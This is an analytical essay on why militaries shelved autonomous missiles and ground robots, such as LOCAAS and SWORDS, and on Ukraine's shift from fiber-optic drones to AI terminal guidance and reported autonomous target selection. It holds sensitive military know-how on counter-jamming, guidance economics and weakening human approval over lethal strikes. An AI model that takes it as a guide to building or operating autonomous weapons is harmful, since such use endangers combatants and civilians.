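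## Autonomous missiles and ground robots that armed forces shelved

Armed forces have also given up weapons that no treaty or rule forbade. Between 1994 and 2015 the US armed forces dropped two missiles that could search for their own targets, a robot with a machine gun and a robot pack mule. Practical problems contributed to all four decisions, though not always the problems people usually cite.

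Only the two missiles could attack a target that no person had picked. A soldier controlled the armed robot, and the mule carried no weapon. The robots are still useful comparisons, because noise, weak radio links and mistrust of machines could slow the adoption of autonomous weapons too.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies itself into its target. The first version to enter service, in 1982, was meant to sink ships several hundred miles away. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the crew launched it in the general direction of an enemy ship. Some distance short of the ship's expected position, the missile began to weave back and forth, searching for radar signals and using its own radar to lock on to a target.

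The crew intended to hit a particular ship, but the missile determined which ship it hit. This places it between terminal guidance and autonomous target selection. If the intended ship had left and a freighter had taken its place, the crew would not have known.

The Navy withdrew the missile in 1994 and converted it to attack targets on land, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. The fleet could not identify and target ships at such distances at the time, according to a 2016 history from the U.S. Naval Institute, and a fast ship could move a long way while the missile was in the air. By a rough calculation, a Tomahawk flying at 500 miles per hour needs half an hour to cover 250 miles. In that time a ship making 30 knots travels about 17 miles, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 900 square miles.

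Hitting the wrong ship would have been a military problem even for a navy with no ethical concerns, because it would have wasted an expensive missile, left the enemy ship afloat and perhaps warned its crew. It could also have killed neutral sailors. Some officers must have worried about that, but the Institute's history mentions neither law nor ethics.

The targeting problem doesn't explain why the Navy withdrew the missile when it did, because the problem had existed since 1982 and the Navy kept the missile for 12 years anyway. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up, which removed the only rival fleet large enough to justify such a weapon. That year the Navy also used the land-attack Tomahawk in war for the first time, firing 297 at Iraq. Ships have a limited number of launch tubes, and after 1991 a missile that could hit targets on land was more useful than one that might find an enemy ship.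 The Navy probably tolerated the targeting problem as long as it faced a large enemy fleet.

### LOCAAS, a munition that looked for vehicles

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, is a better test of attitudes toward autonomy, because it would have chosen its own targets. According to defense analyst Barry Watts's *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a small powered munition that could fly 100 kilometers and then search 50 square kilometers. A laser scanner would measure the shapes of objects on the ground, and software would compare them with a stored catalog of missile launchers, air defenses and armored vehicles. If the software found a match, the munition would attack.

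The Air Force needed a better way to hit mobile missile launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, its crews claimed to have destroyed around 100 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but researchers afterward could not confirm any of them. The launchers came out of hiding, fired and disappeared. A swarm of munitions already searching the area might have caught them.

The technology did well in tests. Warwick reports that on one early flight an unpowered LOCAAS picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tank targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, manufacturer Lockheed Martin later counted five successful flights, one with a live warhead.

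By 2007 Barry Watts expected the Air Force to let the LOCAAS program die. He thought the main problem was that senior officers were reluctant to accept a truly autonomous weapon. His main evidence was that the Air Force insisted on adding a data link so that a person could stop an attack, even though the program was meant to do without one. The crew of an aircraft dropping a laser-guided bomb can call off the attack until the last seconds by switching off the laser, and the Air Force wanted something similar. In a 2011 paper Watts wrote that the service "walked away from LOCAAS" because of unease among senior airmen.

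This is the strongest evidence in the American record that mistrust of autonomy itself stopped a weapon. But Watts infers that motive from what the Air Force did and does not quote an officer who gave it. Other records contain more ordinary objections. According to *Powered LOCAAS ACTD*, a briefing slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, reviewers rejected a 1997 proposal to demonstrate the complete weapon because the concept needed more work, the Army would not pay, and they doubted that the seeker and recognition software were mature. That last objection was much weaker by 2005, when the software was working better than expected.

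The price had also risen. DARPA had aimed for $33,000 per munition in 1998 dollars. By late 2005 the program manager expected each one to cost about $75,000, and only if the Pentagon bought 50,000, for a total of $3.75 billion.

Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that autonomous attack had become the Air Force's top priority in armament development, but that the future of LOCAAS might depend on putting a person in the loop. Lockheed Martin then flew a version that searched an area and reported targets, with an operator in the loop.

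Adding an operator weakened the argument for buying the weapon. If someone has to watch the video and approve the attack, a reusable drone with missiles can do the same job and stay in the air much longer. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Cheap, Fast, Deadly*, the Army looked at the economics of the Loitering Attack Missile, a close relative of LOCAAS that could circle for 30 minutes, and asked why it should not just field a real drone. Watts suspects that fear of autonomy influenced the Army too, but concedes that cost may have contributed.

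American forces also faced a different enemy after 2003. They were mostly fighting insurgents who drove ordinary cars and pickup trucks, so a catalog of military vehicles was of little use.

The senior airmen seem to have worried about losing control of the weapons. Watts writes of robots "running amok" and compares the danger to accidents with factory robots. That worry can be purely military. Suppose the software mistook a harmless object for a launcher once in every 500 square kilometers. A hundred munitions, each searching 50 square kilometers, would come across about ten false targets. If the area held three real launchers, most of the attacks would hit the wrong thing. Even a commander who cared nothing for the people in a misidentified truck would have good reason to want a person to check the targets.

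In practice the two fears overlap. Kosan warned in an Air Force study that enemies might place mobile targets where a strike would endanger civilians, and treated the resulting deaths as a danger in politically sensitive wars. Such deaths are a political danger because people think they are wrong, so a norm against killing civilians probably made the data link more valuable. There is much less evidence of a separate norm against letting software decide, and the Pentagon had no directive on autonomous weapons until 2012.

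### SWORDS, the armed robots in Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Remote Direct-Action System) to Iraq. Each was a Talon, a small tracked robot that bomb-disposal teams already used, with a machine gun on top. A soldier drove it and fired the gun by remote control. The first armed version took six months and about $2 million to develop and cost $200,000 per robot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*.

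The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robots had turned on their own side almost at once and that the Army had retired them from combat. This popular story came from a remark by Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programs, that the gun had started moving when nobody meant it to.

People involved in the program gave a less dramatic account. A spokeswoman for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, said the robots had moved without a command three times, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. A loose wire caused one movement, a broken solder joint caused another, and in the third a motor burned out and the robot slid backward down a hill. All three happened before the robots passed their safety certification. The company was defending its product, but Fahey himself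 confirmed that the robots were still in Iraq and said that no gun had ever fired on its own.

*Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, by Magnuson, reports that senior Army leaders were not comfortable sending armed ground robots on combat missions in Iraq for safety reasons, so soldiers kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, asked "why not just put it on a tripod." Fahey said of the robot that "everybody lost confidence in it." In a later column, *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, Magnuson traced the mistrust to a demonstration for Army leaders shortly before deployment, where a robot moved without a command.

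The other official explanation was a lack of money. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) quotes an Army spokesman who said that limited funding was holding up 80 more robots the Army had approved. At $200,000 each, they would have cost $16 million, a small sum in a war that cost billions of dollars a month. The Army could have found the money if commanders had been asking for the robots, so the lack of funds looks more like a result of the mistrust than a separate cause.

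The robots also had weaknesses that better wiring would not have fixed. Shay (2010) points out in *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper, that each robot needed its own operator. In a city, concrete and steel blocked the radio signal, so the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards. The robot therefore freed no soldiers for other work and didn't take its operator far from danger. *Gun-toting robots* says that a child with a baseball bat could have defeated it at close range.

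Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, opposed using armed robots in Iraq and Afghanistan mainly because, she argued, they made violations of the law of war more likely, undermined counterinsurgency and went against the ethics of the military profession. But she was urging commanders to adopt this view in 2010, after the test was over, and she did not know whether technical problems or policy had ended it. No one quoted above, including Shay, identifies an officer who refused to use SWORDS on moral grounds.

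Fahey did worry about how people would react to an accident. He said that if something went badly wrong, the Army might be unable to field an armed robot for 10 to 20 years. This was a practical judgment about reliability, but he made it expecting the public to forgive a faulty robot less readily than a faulty truck. Almost a decade later, Magnuson found that the United States had no armed ground robots in its inventory.

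### LS3 and Uran-9

The Legged Squad Support System, or LS3, was a four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics developed for DARPA and the Marine Corps to carry 400 pounds of equipment over ground too rough for vehicles. Its autonomy was limited to following a marine and picking its own footing.

The popular account, that the Marines shelved the LS3 robot because it was too loud, is mostly right. Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, told Military.com at the end of 2015 that marines had seen LS3 as a loud robot that would give away their position. The noise came from its gasoline engine. DARPA had said in 2012 that engineers had made the robot about ten times quieter, so that marines could hold a normal conversation beside it, but that is still loud for a patrol trying to hide. The Marines also tried Spot, a smaller electric robot, which was quiet but could carry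 only about 40 pounds.

LS3's noise counted against it because it made the robot easier to detect. The Marines also had not worked out how to repair it in the field or how to fit it into an ordinary patrol. Since the robot was unarmed, a norm against machines that kill cannot have been the reason they shelved it.

Russia's Uran-9, an armored vehicle of about 12 tons with a 30-millimeter cannon and anti-tank missiles, performed poorly when Russia tried it in Syria. A crew drives it by remote control from another vehicle. In 2018, a researcher from a Defense Ministry institute described the results at a conference. Among buildings, the operators could control it from only 300 to 500 meters away. They lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Its sensors could not spot targets as far away as its designers had promised, and it could not fire accurately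 while moving.

The institute's researchers concluded that ground robots would not be able to carry out ordinary combat missions for another 10 to 15 years. Russia nevertheless accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019, so official adoption is weak evidence that a weapon works. A 12-ton robot tank becomes an obstacle if it loses contact with its operators for an hour. This could be remedied with a better radio or with software that lets the vehicle continue without them. Lost connections can therefore discredit remote-controlled weapons while making autonomous ones more attractive.

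### Why Harpy succeeded

Armed forces did adopt Harpy, an autonomous munition from Israel Aerospace Industries that dates from around 1990. Harpy launches from a truck and circles over an area, searching for radar signals. When it detects a signal that matches its stored list of enemy radars, it dives into the source. Nobody has to approve the attack or know in advance where the radar is. Israel sold Harpy to several countries, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

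LOCAAS had to recognize the shape of a silent vehicle that might be under a net or parked beside a similar truck. Harpy detects signals from air-defense radars, and the risk of a mistake is much smaller because few civilian devices send out similar signals. Harpy can also be useful when it finds no target, because enemy crews who switch off their radars for fear of it can no longer guide missiles at Israeli aircraft.

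Harpy was easier to accept morally for some of the same reasons. It aims at military equipment and is less likely than LOCAAS to mistake a civilian object for its target. Its success therefore can't show whether practical value or moral acceptability mattered more, but it does count against the idea that armed forces shared a general norm against autonomous target selection. When the United States objected in 2004 to Israeli work on China's Harpies, it did so because China might use them against Taiwan or American forces, not because the weapon chose its own targets.

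Israel's next version, Harop, added a camera and an operator so it could attack targets that do not emit signals, which were much harder for software of the time to identify. The company had already sold a fully autonomous munition, but it put a person in control when the recognition problem became more like the one LOCAAS faced.

### Which ideas came back

The United States later brought back long-range anti-ship missiles. In 2016 the Tomahawk could still attack only targets on land, and the Navy was looking for a missile that could hit both ships and land targets. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which DARPA had begun developing in 2009, became available on American bombers in 2018. The crew assigns the missile a target, and its sensors then distinguish that ship from others nearby. By 2021 the anti-ship Tomahawk was also returning, as the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, according to the blog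 Navy Matters (2021).

By then, ships were easier to find at a distance. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* describes how an aircraft or ship can track the target and send updates through fleet headquarters to a Tomahawk in flight. Raytheon, the manufacturer, was also testing a receiver that would let the missile home in on an enemy's radar by itself.

But the US Navy also faced a strong rival again. The Hoover Institution says the Navy is spreading out its ships and giving more of them long-range anti-ship missiles because adversaries have improved their own missiles and scouting. Better targeting and a stronger rival arrived in the same years, so the missiles' return does not show which mattered more. Either way, it fits a practical explanation of the 1994 decision.

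The idea behind LOCAAS has so far returned only in trials, such as Ukraine's near Bakhmut, with cheap cameras instead of a laser scanner.

Ground robots have made the clearest comeback. KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimates that Ukrainian companies produced $252 million worth in 2025, nearly six times as much as in 2024. More than 50 companies were in the market. The true figure is probably higher, because volunteers pay for some robots and brigades build others themselves. The estimate is equal to about 4% of the value of the aerial drones Ukraine's manufacturers produced, which was $6.3 billion. Production of ground robots should grow again in 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) reports that the Defense Ministry exceeded all its supply targets for ground robots in 2025 and planned further increases for 2026.

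Most of these robots do what the Marines wanted LS3 to do. Supply and evacuation models, which carry ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back, made up 61% of the market in 2025, and their output grew by 556%. The Atlantic Council cites a BBC report from November 2025 that robots were delivering up to 90% of the supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk. Production of robots that drive up to a target and explode grew even faster, by 967%, but from almost nothing.

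Ukraine uses some armed robots too. Officers of its Third Army Corps said that in late 2025 a single robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers present. It needed maintenance and more ammunition every 48 hours. This is close to the use Quinn mocked in Iraq, a robot serving as a tripod. A robot added little in Iraq because a soldier could hold the same position at tolerable risk, but in Ukraine that soldier is likely to die, and often there is no soldier to send.

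Ground robots have become more valuable relative to the alternatives, mainly because the alternatives have become much worse. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the army's shortage of people. Front-line units often have only 50% to 60% of their authorized strength, and in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometers of front. Aerial drones have also made it extremely dangerous to drive a truck near the fighting. A small robot is harder to spot than a truck and, according to the Atlantic Council, harder to jam than an aerial drone.

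The robots still cannot do most of what infantry does. When small groups of Russian soldiers slip into a town, Ukraine needs soldiers to clear the buildings and hold them. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, has said that robots reduce casualties but cannot yet replace people at scale. KSE Institute advises investors to look for robots with several backup communication channels, sturdier construction, and more autonomy in loading and choosing routes. It also notes that military AI in Ukraine still mostly keeps a person in the loop. Ukraine has brought back the remote-controlled gun and the robot mule, but its robots are gaining autonomy mostly in driving.

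The dates below show roughly how long the practical obstacles lasted. In most cases, a different army overcame them with a somewhat different machine.

| System | Main obstacle | Shelved or failed | Closest successor in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Finding and identifying distant ships | 1994 | Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, 2018 | 24 years |
| LOCAAS | Trust in target recognition, cost compared with drones | About 2007 | Ukrainian trials around 2024, no wide use by mid-2026 | 17 years to trials |
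| SWORDS | Unreliable controls, short radio range | 2007–08 | Armed robots in Ukraine, 2025 | About 17 years |
| LS3 | Noise, repairs | 2015 | Supply robots in Ukraine, 2025 | About 10 years |
| Uran-9 | Lost radio contact, weak sensors | 2018 | Smaller armed robots in Ukraine, 2025 | About 7 years, for simpler tasks |

The engineering took less time than these gaps suggest. Foster-Miller fixed the faults in SWORDS with extra solder and backup circuits and had a better-armed successor ready by 2010, but the US Army still did not buy armed robots. Ukraine's supply robots avoid LS3's trouble by using wheels and tracks, which engineers could have done in 2015. Much of the delay occurred because armies could manage without these machines. Ukraine needed ground robots, and its output of them grew almost sixfold in a single year.

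## Ukraine: AI guidance against fiber-optic cable

Ukraine still uses ground robots far less than aerial drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defense minister, credits drones with about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Most attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which both armies work hard to jam. Engineers have found two ways around jamming. A fiber-optic cable keeps the pilot connected, while terminal guidance finishes the attack without the pilot. Because the same armies chose between the two in the same years and for the same job, and only terminal guidance hands part of the attack to software, this is the closest case to a live test of what slows autonomy down.

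### How jamming stops a piloted drone

An FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands, usually by radio. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. The pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. Unlike consumer drones, which steady themselves, an FPV drone needs constant manual control, so even a short interruption can make it crash.

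CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, describes two ways Russia jams drones. Portable jammers protect a tank or gun within a radius of 200 to 300 meters, so a drone loses contact with its pilot in the last seconds of flight. Larger stations with their own generators cover a much wider area, so a drone may lose contact soon after takeoff. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones as well.

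Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit. CSIS found that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15%. Even highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50% of the time.

### What each remedy does

A fiber-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass fiber that unwinds behind it. Commands and video travel through the fiber as light, so a radio jammer has no effect. The pilot sees a clear picture all the way to the target and can fly behind hills, through woods or into a hangar. Radio detectors don't pick up the drone, so soldiers who rely on them get no warning.

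The spool is bulky. According to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield, Ukraine is racing* (2025), it requires a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery, which make the drone slower, clumsier and easier to shoot down. The fiber can break. It also glints in the sun, and an enemy can follow it back to the launch site, so crews have to move more often. In spring 2025, most of one Ukrainian regiment's spools held 10 kilometers of fiber, a few held 15, and the regiment was still testing 20-kilometer spools.

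Terminal guidance needs only a small computer and usually a digital camera. CSIS describes how a pilot uses one widespread system, the VGI-9. Before the flight, the pilot enters a PIN, which prevents an enemy who captures the drone from using the targeting function. The pilot then flies toward the target area while the screen shows how strong the jamming is. If the signal fades, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. Once the pilot locks onto a target, the software steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. In a similar system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target in the camera image and another flies the drone.

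Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, which draws on an interview with Bondar, reports that the software flies the drone only for the last 100 to 1,000 meters. That is enough to get through the area a portable jammer covers, but it doesn't help a drone that loses its link to the pilot before the pilot has found a target.

| | Fiber-optic cable | Terminal guidance |
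|---|---|---|
| Added cost | The spool, plus a larger frame, motors and battery | $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's module |
| Added weight | Enough to require a bigger drone | A small board and camera |
| Range | 10 to 20 km of fiber in early 2025 | As far as the pilot's link reaches, then 100 to 1,000 m alone |
| Main way to fail | The fiber breaks, or someone shoots down the slower drone | The link fails before lock-on, or the software loses the target |
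| Training | Ordinary FPV skills, plus practice with the spool | 30 minutes to a day for the automatic functions |
| Detectability | No radio signal, but a visible trail of fiber | Radio signals at least until lock-on |

CSIS puts drones' success rate at around 70 to 80% with guidance and 10 to 20% without it, so one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Interviewees from several military units and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures are estimates by people who use or sell the systems. A drone counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius," so a success may disable a tank without destroying it. The company The Fourth Law claims a smaller gain for its own module. It says the module raises success rates two to four times, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, which would mean 30 to 60% for pilots who start at 15%.

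The module would save money even if only the modest claim were true. The company says the module costs $50 to $100 and adds 10 to 20% to the cost of a drone, which implies a drone worth about $500. At a 15% success rate, each hit uses up about $3,300 worth of drones. If a $100 module only doubled that rate, a hit would cost $2,000, and at 75% it would cost $800. Even at $100, the module would pay for itself by raising the rate from 15% to 18%. If it had worked even moderately well for ordinary operators, price alone probably wouldn't have kept it off most drones in 2024.

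### Why cable came first

Russia tried guiding drones with software before it tried fiber-optic cable. In 2023 it introduced a version of the Lancet drone that could memorize an image of a target and follow it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports faults in this lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armored vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets striking artillery and rocket launchers but never a camouflaged target. Russia then apparently dropped the feature, according to Breaking Defense.

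The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian engineers turned to cable because autonomous targeting was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware. Volunteers developed the Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky, the first fiber-optic drone that Russia used in large numbers. It appeared in August 2024 in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had occupied. A Ukrainian medic there said that the drones watched every supply route and that logistics "just collapsed." A soldier near the town of Toretsk said his brigade had run out of medical evacuation vehicles within a month.

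Ukraine was slower to adopt fiber-optic cable. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, who commanded one of its best drone regiments, estimated that about one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using it effectively. Most of the fiber came from China, and crews were still learning to handle the spools.

Russia pushed for fiber-optic cable before Ukraine did, for reasons of cost and reliability. This counts against the idea that moral concerns about autonomous weapons explain the choice between cable and AI guidance. Unlike AI guidance, cable keeps a person in control throughout, so if such concerns had driven the choice, one would expect Ukraine, which depends on Western support, to have pushed for it first.

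In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted for that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the 10,000 figure counted only drones that definitely had the software, and that the real total might be much higher. She estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, though the government had published no target.

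The Institute for the Study of War found that by early June 2025 neither side was using AI-guided drones at scale, and both were concentrating on fiber-optic drones. In summer 2024, the head of one Ukrainian drone company had blamed weak guidance algorithms. He also said Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so drones struggled to keep their link after launch. Another manufacturer, who had tested the technology for almost two years, called it "raw" in May 2025. It normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but pilots had trouble getting quadcopters, the usual type of FPV, close enough to a target. The software had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras could not recognize a target from 500 meters.

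A tank 500 meters away is hard to make out with a cheap camera. If the camera spreads a 90-degree view across 640 pixels, its picture at that distance is a kilometer wide. Each pixel then covers roughly a meter and a half, so a tank 3.5 meters wide fills about two pixels. The pilot has to fly the drone closer, but a portable jammer may cut the link at 300 meters. At 100 kilometers per hour, the drone crosses the 200 meters in between in about seven seconds, and in that time the pilot must find the target, confirm it and lock on.

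Three months earlier, CSIS had reported a longer range, with drones in combat recognizing targets from an average of 1 kilometer. Better cameras may explain part of the difference. But companies had reason to give CSIS their best results, while the manufacturer who complained about the 500-meter limit was criticizing technology he was trying to sell. His account is probably closer to what an ordinary crew could expect that spring.

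Ukraine was also short of money, computing power and people with AI experience, according to the Institute for the Study of War. It was also racing to catch up with Russia's production of fiber-optic drones, which drew attention away from AI guidance as well as offering another way to hit the same targets.

### The spread of terminal guidance since mid-2025

In September 2025 The Fourth Law and Vyriy Drone, one of Ukraine's largest FPV manufacturers, announced that they had begun mass-producing FPV drones with The Fourth Law's module. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that the module's design would allow production of hundreds of thousands of units a month, though this figure is capacity rather than actual output. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, reported that more than a dozen major drone manufacturers were integrating the technology. By January 2026 both sides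 were fielding drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes two waves of AI-guided drones. Short-range FPV quadcopters began to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026, and that spring they began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

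Value over replacement may explain the second wave. Guidance seems to have made the most difference where it was most reliable and cable was too short. Cable is a good substitute for terminal guidance at 10 kilometers, but the longest spools in the regiment mentioned above would have covered less than a tenth of 150 miles. Middle-strike drones also fly like the fixed-wing models on which the software already worked in May 2025.

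Good counts of AI-guided drones are scarce after 2024. Axe writes that Ukraine builds millions of FPVs and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, but those totals include drones without AI. It is also unclear whether Ukraine reached the one-half share that Bondar expected for 2025. Still, the change since June 2025 is too large for enthusiastic reporting to explain. Axe contrasts it with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian FPV team in early 2025 disillusioned, partly because the drones were so easy to jam.

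The technology has apparently improved as well. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda quoted a Ukrainian soldier who said that AI could see a target from a kilometer away and mark it with a square when the pilot might not see it. That is twice the distance at which the cameras failed in May 2025, though one soldier's praise is weaker evidence than a test. Guidance has also spread to interceptors, small drones that attack other drones in the air. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives them success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance, which is a best case from a friendly source, and credits them with nearly 30% of aerial kills.

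Russia returned to machine vision too. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that steers itself to a target after an operator chooses it. On June 19, 2025, observers confirmed the first combat use of a Shahed, Russia's main long-range attack drone, equipped with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. The radio suggests a person could still take part.

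### Drones reported to choose their own targets

The Russian V2U drone appears to let software choose its targets. In May 2025 a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert observed six V2Us flying as a group, with wings of different colors so that they could recognize one another. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the V2U carries a 3-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometers, navigates by comparing the ground with images, and detects, classifies and selects targets without needing an operator to approve the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six.

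*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) mentions the same kind of visual markings on the V2U, so the two accounts probably describe the same drone. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone.

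The missing parts are better evidence of independent target selection than the computer, which, like the one in the Zaporizhzhia wreck, could also run terminal guidance. Without a link, no one can approve a target during the flight. The missing parts are not conclusive on their own, because someone could have loaded the position or picture of a fixed target before launch. Bondar also relies on the drones' behavior in combat, which included selecting targets independently.

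Other experts were more doubtful. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on interviews with more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, apparently from early 2026. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was still missing and that Russian operators still chose the targets. But a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, known as Walrus, said both sides already had the capability and were not using it widely. Walrus's view fits the evidence on the V2U better, because Russia has probably used autonomous target selection. There is little evidence of how often the drone found the right target.

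Even at 30 to 50 launches a day for a full year, Russia would have used only 11,000 to 18,000 of these drones, less than 1% of the number of drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024. Frontliner also reports that Russia introduced another machine-vision drone in 2026, the Geran-4, which "detects and strikes targets on its own." This could mean that the drone selects its own targets or that it searches for a target a person chose before launch.

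The clearest Ukrainian claim concerns the trial near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, which New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made public on June 10. Kokhanovskyi, the developer, said the ten quadcopters hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. That is perhaps two or three hits from ten drones, no better than a skilled pilot might manage.

The account depends on the claims of Kokhanovskyi, a drone maker, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed it. His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He also said the drones would kill everything they found in the area. An army can use such a weapon only where it is sure it has no soldiers of its own, which is hard to guarantee when small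 groups from both sides are mixed along the front.

Ukraine has also tested a larger drone that carries two FPVs up to 300 kilometers. In May 2025 Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, announced that it could autonomously find, identify and strike targets, including aircraft and air defenses. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone really was.

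The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy remains rare and that armies use AI mainly to steer through jamming, avoid collisions and finish attacks on targets that people have chosen.

### Rules on human approval

Ukraine's Defense Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. Small Wars Journal describes the same rule as a ban on AI in the final stage. Taken literally, such a ban would outlaw the terminal guidance Ukraine is buying in bulk, so UNITED24's version is more plausible.

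The rule's legal basis is weak. UNITED24 also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons, and in 2025 CSIS found no definition of the term in Ukrainian law. A ministry can usually change its own rules faster than a parliament can amend a law. Officers told CSIS that they wanted as much autonomy as possible wherever it helped, and that people should keep only the decision to attack.

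Companies are openly preparing to move beyond terminal guidance. The Fourth Law has a five-stage plan that starts with terminal guidance and ends with drones that take off, find a target, bomb it and return in radio silence. A kit from the company ZIR already detects infantry, military vehicles and civilian cars, and its autopilot lets users load a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone. Once a kit can do both terminal guidance and autonomous target selection, the ministry's rule may be the only thing limiting users to terminal guidance.

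Even where people follow the rule, it may come to give them less control. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument," because operators come under pressure to defer to a faster machine. The soldier quoted by Radio Svoboda described a similar situation, in which the software marks a target the pilot might not be able to see. A pilot who approves a target without seeing it is technically choosing it but can't check it independently.

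Bondar describes Russia's general approach to AI as light regulation and experimentation, combined with growing central control. She reports that Russia kept developing the V2U even after it had caused civilian casualties. If Russia has a rule requiring human approval, the V2U suggests that it has little effect.

### What slowed each side

Some of the hesitation was at least partly moral. Euromaidan Press reports that many Ukrainians and even some Russians are wary of autonomous weapons, especially if mistakes could kill their own troops, but it concludes that such reservations have done little to slow the race. Ukraine's rule on verification and the government's silence about the 2024 trial suggest that officials see a disadvantage in admitting to autonomous attacks. None of the accounts above describes a superior who rejected, on legal or moral grounds, a commander's request to use autonomous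 target selection.

Allies' opinion could also slow adoption, since Ukraine relies on foreign money and weapons. Small Wars Journal warns that American forces could have trouble working with allies who set different standards of human control. But prominent American companies have helped Ukraine move faster. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes the work of Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Perennial Autonomy, a drone company founded by Google's former head Eric Schmidt. Perennial Autonomy, formerly called Swift Beat, makes the Hornet, one of the drones now hitting Russian supply vehicles. In May 2026 Fedorov, by then defense minister, said partners could train their AI on data from a modern war while Ukraine got "faster development of autonomous systems."

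An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, including tanks, even though the developers had plenty of tank footage for training. "Our training models are not good right now," he said. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said his own model identified Russian targets with more than 80% certainty. Snow can cause errors in software whose training data included little of it. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Russia repainted aircraft and covered them with tires to keep recognition software from identifying them.

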